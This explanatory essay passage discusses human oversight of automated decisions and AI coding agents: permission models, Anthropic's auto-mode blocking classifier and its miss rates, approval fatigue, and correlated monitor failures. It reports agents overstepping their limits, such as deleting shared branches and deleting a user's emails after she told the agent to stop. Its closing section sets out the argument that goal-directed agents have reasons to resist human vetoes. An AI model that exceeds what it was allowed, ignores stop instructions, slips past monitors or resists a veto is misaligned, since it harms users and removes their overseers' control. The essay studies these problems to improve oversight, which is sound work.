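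The EDPS shares much of this concern and warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect staff to catch its errors. Organisations can also blame the employee who approved the decision when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

One could reply that failures like those in Poland and Australia show only that bad working conditions produce bad reviews. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer must have the means to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, real freedom to overrule it and intentions that fit the role. The paper also calls for sufficient time, proper training and protection from reprisals.

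Some remedies are fairly cheap. An office can have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the computer's answer. It can also show trainees examples of the system's mistakes, which research suggests reduces automation bias. Airport security goes further by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images and telling screeners at once whether they caught or missed them. A benefits office could likewise mix in deliberately wrong decisions to check that its reviewers are paying attention, as long as it removed them before they reached claimants.

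The AI Act covers some of Sterz's conditions better than others. Article 14 deals with the means to intervene and with information, and Article 26(2) requires authority, training and support. The act cannot easily ensure that reviewers care more about the applicant than about their employer's targets, the weakness found in the 2025 experiment. It also sets no minimum time for each case.

The reply is also expensive to put into practice because reviews take staff time. If an office makes 10,000 decisions a month and each review takes 20 minutes, it needs about 24 full-time reviewers, assuming each works 140 hours a month. If it allows two minutes per review, it needs two or three. An office that bought the software to save on staff will be tempted to choose the two-minute review, and Green's criticism then applies in full.

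The office could instead review a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. If 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of the errors. The other 190 will stand unless the people affected complain, but finding ten errors gives reviewers good reason to suspect a fault and stop the system. A fault that affects only a small group is easier to miss. If the program wrongly refuses half of the 100 claimants with an unusual kind of income, the sample will contain only two or three of those refusals, which reviewers could mistake for ordinary errors. The EDPS therefore recommends that samples represent different groups and include more of the high-risk cases.

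The reply to Green is therefore convincing for systems that work reasonably well and for offices willing to pay for proper review. It is much less convincing when the system is unsound from the start, because reviewers then have to correct a large share of its output, and that output will often influence their corrections. For such systems, the EDPS wants public evaluation and approval before deployment, and a ban on any that violate the law or fundamental rights. It thinks employers should reject emotion recognition in recruitment rather than appoint somebody to check its results.

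## Approving and stopping the actions of AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program built on a language model that can act as well as write text, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. A software developer working with an agent may have to answer a new approval request every few seconds, whereas an office reviewer may have two minutes per file. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents are most commonly used.

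Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a website loads slowly. The agent might read 40 files, edit three, run a dozen tests and delete an old copy of the database. The developer probably does not need to approve the reading but would want to hear about the deletion beforehand.

### Four ways to give permission

In the simplest arrangement, the agent asks for approval before each action. Until 2026, this was the default in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes that default as asking before every file change and every command. This is management by consent, so the agent waits until the developer responds.

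Some products request approval for larger steps. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin presents a plan for approval and later submits the finished code for review. OpenAI's Codex requests approval when the agent needs to reach beyond its *sandbox*, a closed-off area of the computer.

Users can also write rules that allow some kinds of action and forbid others, which gives consent or a veto in advance. The rules work without anyone at the screen, but a broad rule may allow actions that its author did not foresee.

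A third arrangement approves every action automatically and gives the user a stop button. This resembles management by exception, except that there is usually no countdown before each action. If the developer presses "stop" after the agent has deleted the database copy, this prevents the remaining steps but does not restore the copy.

In the fourth arrangement, a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This second model then holds the veto, and the person may never hear of an action that passes the check.

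| Arrangement | If the person does not respond | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | The agent waits | Consent |
| List of allowed actions | The agent carries out actions on the list | Consent in advance |
| Automatic approval with a stop button | The agent carries on | Exception, usually without a countdown |
| Blocking model | The agent carries on unless the model blocks it | Machine veto |

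The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is.

### How the blocking model works

Anthropic introduced a blocking model in March 2026 under the name "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software handles each action:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user's narrower rules allow.
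2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can inspect and undo them later.
3. A fast filter checks everything else. It answers only "block" or "allow", and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

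The limit in the last step keeps the agent from retrying indefinitely, as the rerouting system in the earlier example could.

The blocking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification could not influence the decision.

The agent cannot override the block, but the user can usually still approve the action. For a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

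Anthropic reports that, over the whole process, the model blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It let through 17 per cent of a sample of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had asked for. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10 and 30 per cent. The model also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

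The fast filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Anthropic therefore accepted missing more dangerous actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

The earlier inequality for a final veto suggests that, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the block is worth having when a dangerous action does more than about five times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. This condition is easy to meet, because a wrongly blocked agent often only has to try again, whereas a dangerous action may destroy a week's work.

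In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An incident the company logged shows how this mistake can arise. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The user had agreed to a task but not to everything the agent would do to complete it, much as the pilots had approved a change of runway without realising what else would change.

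### What Anthropic's usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from before auto mode existed. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of *turns* (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, which is a move from management by consent to management by exception.

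That reading is reasonable, but the figures do not show that monitoring is effective. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Such interruptions may improve the result without preventing harm. People who dislike automatic approval may also have stopped using the product, which would raise the average among those who remained. The data come from one company, and Anthropic's own model classified the reasons.

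Anthropic wrote in its description of auto mode that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, so they do not approve everything out of habit.

As with the Spanish police officers who nearly always agreed with their program, the acceptance rate alone cannot show how carefully users read the prompts.

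To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the researchers tested them much as airport security tests its screeners, by replacing the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run.

13.6 per cent of the testers rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

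The testers and auto mode also tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through, so a person and the model together would have stopped 89.6 per cent, hardly more than the model alone.

Those results favour the blocking model, although the gap may be smaller in real work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a wrong click. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people let it run longer.

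The company also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

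In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as a configuration for health data. Users who keep the default settings have therefore moved from management by consent to a machine veto.

### Independent studies of approval fatigue

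*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many approval requests. Researchers with no product to sell have also found signs of it, mostly by asking developers about their habits.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission. Of those 107, 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default, and 33.6 per cent had become less careful over time. But 76.6 per cent checked more closely when the agent wanted to write or delete something or gain more privileges. Developers seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, and they may overlook a harmful one that looks routine.

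Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, not significantly lower than among the rest. Reviewing code does not make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

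Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not use more safeguards to compensate.

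Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample was representative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) instead examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear its effect on the files. Some reports fell into both groups.

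The second problem would remain even if users received only one prompt a day, because a developer who reads a command carefully may still not know which files it will delete.

One apparent remedy is to let users decide in advance rather than in the middle of a task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

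The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40 per cent. This was 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests.

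People who approved each action did slightly better than automated review in this experiment, but far worse in Anthropic's test. The reason may be that bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's test. More than a third of the actions in Yan's short simulated day deserved a refusal, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command in a session that could contain dozens of harmless prompts. Real work is probably closer to Anthropic's test in this respect.

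### An agent that did not stop

Yan also recounts an incident in which management by consent failed. A safety researcher told an open-source agent with access to her real inbox to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting her messages without confirmation and continued after she told it to stop. The account is brief and second-hand, and does not record what ended the deletions.

The researcher had expressed both her request for consent and her veto in words. A language model uses such instructions when it generates its next action, but it may fail to follow them. A permission rule in the surrounding software, by contrast, can hold back a deletion whatever the model has generated. Yan draws the same distinction between an instruction and an enforced limit.

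Developers often rely on written instructions where they could use enforced limits, or where no suitable control exists. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written into the instruction file for Claude Code. An automatic classifier marked 16.6 per cent of them as enforceable by a built-in control, but human reviewers found only about a third of those matches correct, so the true share may be nearer 6 per cent. The controls can block a particular command or folder, but they cannot express a rule such as "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains.

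The same distinction applies to stopping. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a stop button or a similar procedure, and a typed request that the agent may ignore does not seem to qualify. More generally, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* that a refusal stops an action only on the routes that pass through it.

Even with a reliable stop button, a user may act too late to prevent damage. If an agent deletes two messages a second and the user needs 15 seconds to notice and react, it will delete 30 messages before she stops it. Email software could limit the damage by moving deleted messages to a folder from which she can restore them. This would let her override deletions she was too slow to veto.

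### Fewer prompts, or consent for what cannot be undone?

If people stop reading prompts when there are too many, it makes sense for agents to ask fewer questions. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions by agents using its models through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day and sought approval only for the irreversible ones would ask about four times a day.

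Anthropic also argues that lawmakers should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the independent evidence on approval fatigue supports it.

A system that prompts users less often must rely more on other limits on its agents. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that combines prompts with such limits. By default, its agents may read files and edit those in the user's project without asking, but they need confirmation to write elsewhere in the user's files or to submit a computing job. The restriction on writing outside the project also protects the settings that determine what the agents may do.

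*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes more generally that an agent's freedom should depend on the consequences of an action, whether someone can reverse it, how urgent it is, how easily someone can check the result, and whether an attacker might interfere. By these criteria, an agent might correct a spelling mistake on a test page by itself but ask before emailing 10,000 customers.

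Ghanem thinks some checks do not need a human. In a 2025 competition that prohibited human help, automated systems found 54 of the 63 security flaws the organisers had planted. But he reserves three tasks for people: deciding what the software should do, being accountable for it, and halting it as a last resort.

He also warns that an AI check is weaker than it looks if it tends to fail in the same situations as the system it checks, as neighbouring Patriot radars may have done. Suppose an agent faces 10,000 situations, 1,000 of them hard. It proposes something dangerous in 1 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones, or 290 times. The blocking model misses a dangerous action in 10 per cent of easy situations and 50 per cent of hard ones, an average of 14 per cent over all situations. It lets through 109 dangerous actions, not the 41 or so that the average would suggest,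 because 200 of the 290 arise in hard situations.

This matters for auto mode because the agent and the model that checks it both come from Anthropic. Ghanem suggests other checks, such as software with fixed rules or a model with different origins. He has not measured the effect across all the roles he discusses, and Anthropic's testers show that people can also miss the same problems that a machine misses.

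Others still want humans to approve serious actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Recognising these actions is difficult. When Yan used a language model to sort 100 unfamiliar tools by what they do, its main label agreed with the human one for 90 per cent of them. If a program labels a deletion as harmless, it never asks the user to approve it, just as a false missile track removed the consent step that might have saved the F/A-18. A cautious design would therefore ask whenever the classification is uncertain, although this would add some prompts.

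Asking users for approval only rarely will not be enough either. Anthropic's testers approved more than 80 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can undo the action. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not only a single action, so that users do not have to refuse the same idea in another form.

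The most promising use of human consent therefore seems to be a few prompts that describe irreversible consequences in plain words. None of these experiments tested whether people would read such prompts carefully. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests they might, though users may have rejected many of those plans as a matter of taste.

### Would an agent have a reason to resist a veto?

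Anthropic attributes the incidents in its log to overeager attempts to complete a task, and says it does not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. But some researchers worry that more capable agents would have a general reason to resist human control. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) sets out one version of this argument.

A *goal-directed* agent behaves as if it were maximising some quantity, but it need not be conscious or hostile. A veto that lets a person stop such an agent before it reaches its goal lowers the agent's expected result, whatever that goal is.

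Suppose a completed task scores 100 and a stopped one scores 0. A 5 per cent chance that the user will stop the agent lowers the expected score from 100 to 95. An agent that maximises the expected score therefore has a reason to prefer that the user be less likely to intervene.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom first argued that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Clark adds that an agent with a benevolent goal may still have this reason. An agent that maximises human welfare has no reason to kill the people it serves, but protecting their welfare does not necessarily require preserving their power to overrule it. If the goal adds up the welfare of a million people and ten of them hold the veto, any loss to those ten barely changes the total.

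Clark limits the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and assume that an override can never correct a mistake. The result can change without that assumption. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has misunderstood the task. Completing a task scores 100 if the agent understood it and −100 if it did not, and a stopped task scores 0. The expected score without a veto is 80. If the user stops 80 per cent of the misunderstood tasks and 5 per cent of the good ones, the expected score rises to 83.5, so an agent that allows for its own mistakes has a reason to keep the veto.

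That depends on how well the user judges. If the user stopped 10 per cent of the good tasks by mistake, the expected score would be 79, again lower than without the veto. Clark says that uncertain agents prefer to defer only if their uncertainty is realistic and people use the veto sensibly.

Even for an agent with settled goals, the argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its strength. The incentive affects behaviour only if the agent has a worthwhile way to weaken the veto. Clark also acknowledges that researchers disagree about how many real systems have settled goals. The argument does not apply to some proposed designs, which deliberately leave gaps in the agent's preferences so that it does not rank being stopped against carrying on.

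The argument is therefore a reason to test whether capable agents resist being stopped, but not a prediction that they will. It is also a reason for designers to make human vetoes more accurate. In the example, if mistaken stops fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the user would lose less good work and the agent would be better off with the veto, instead of worse off.
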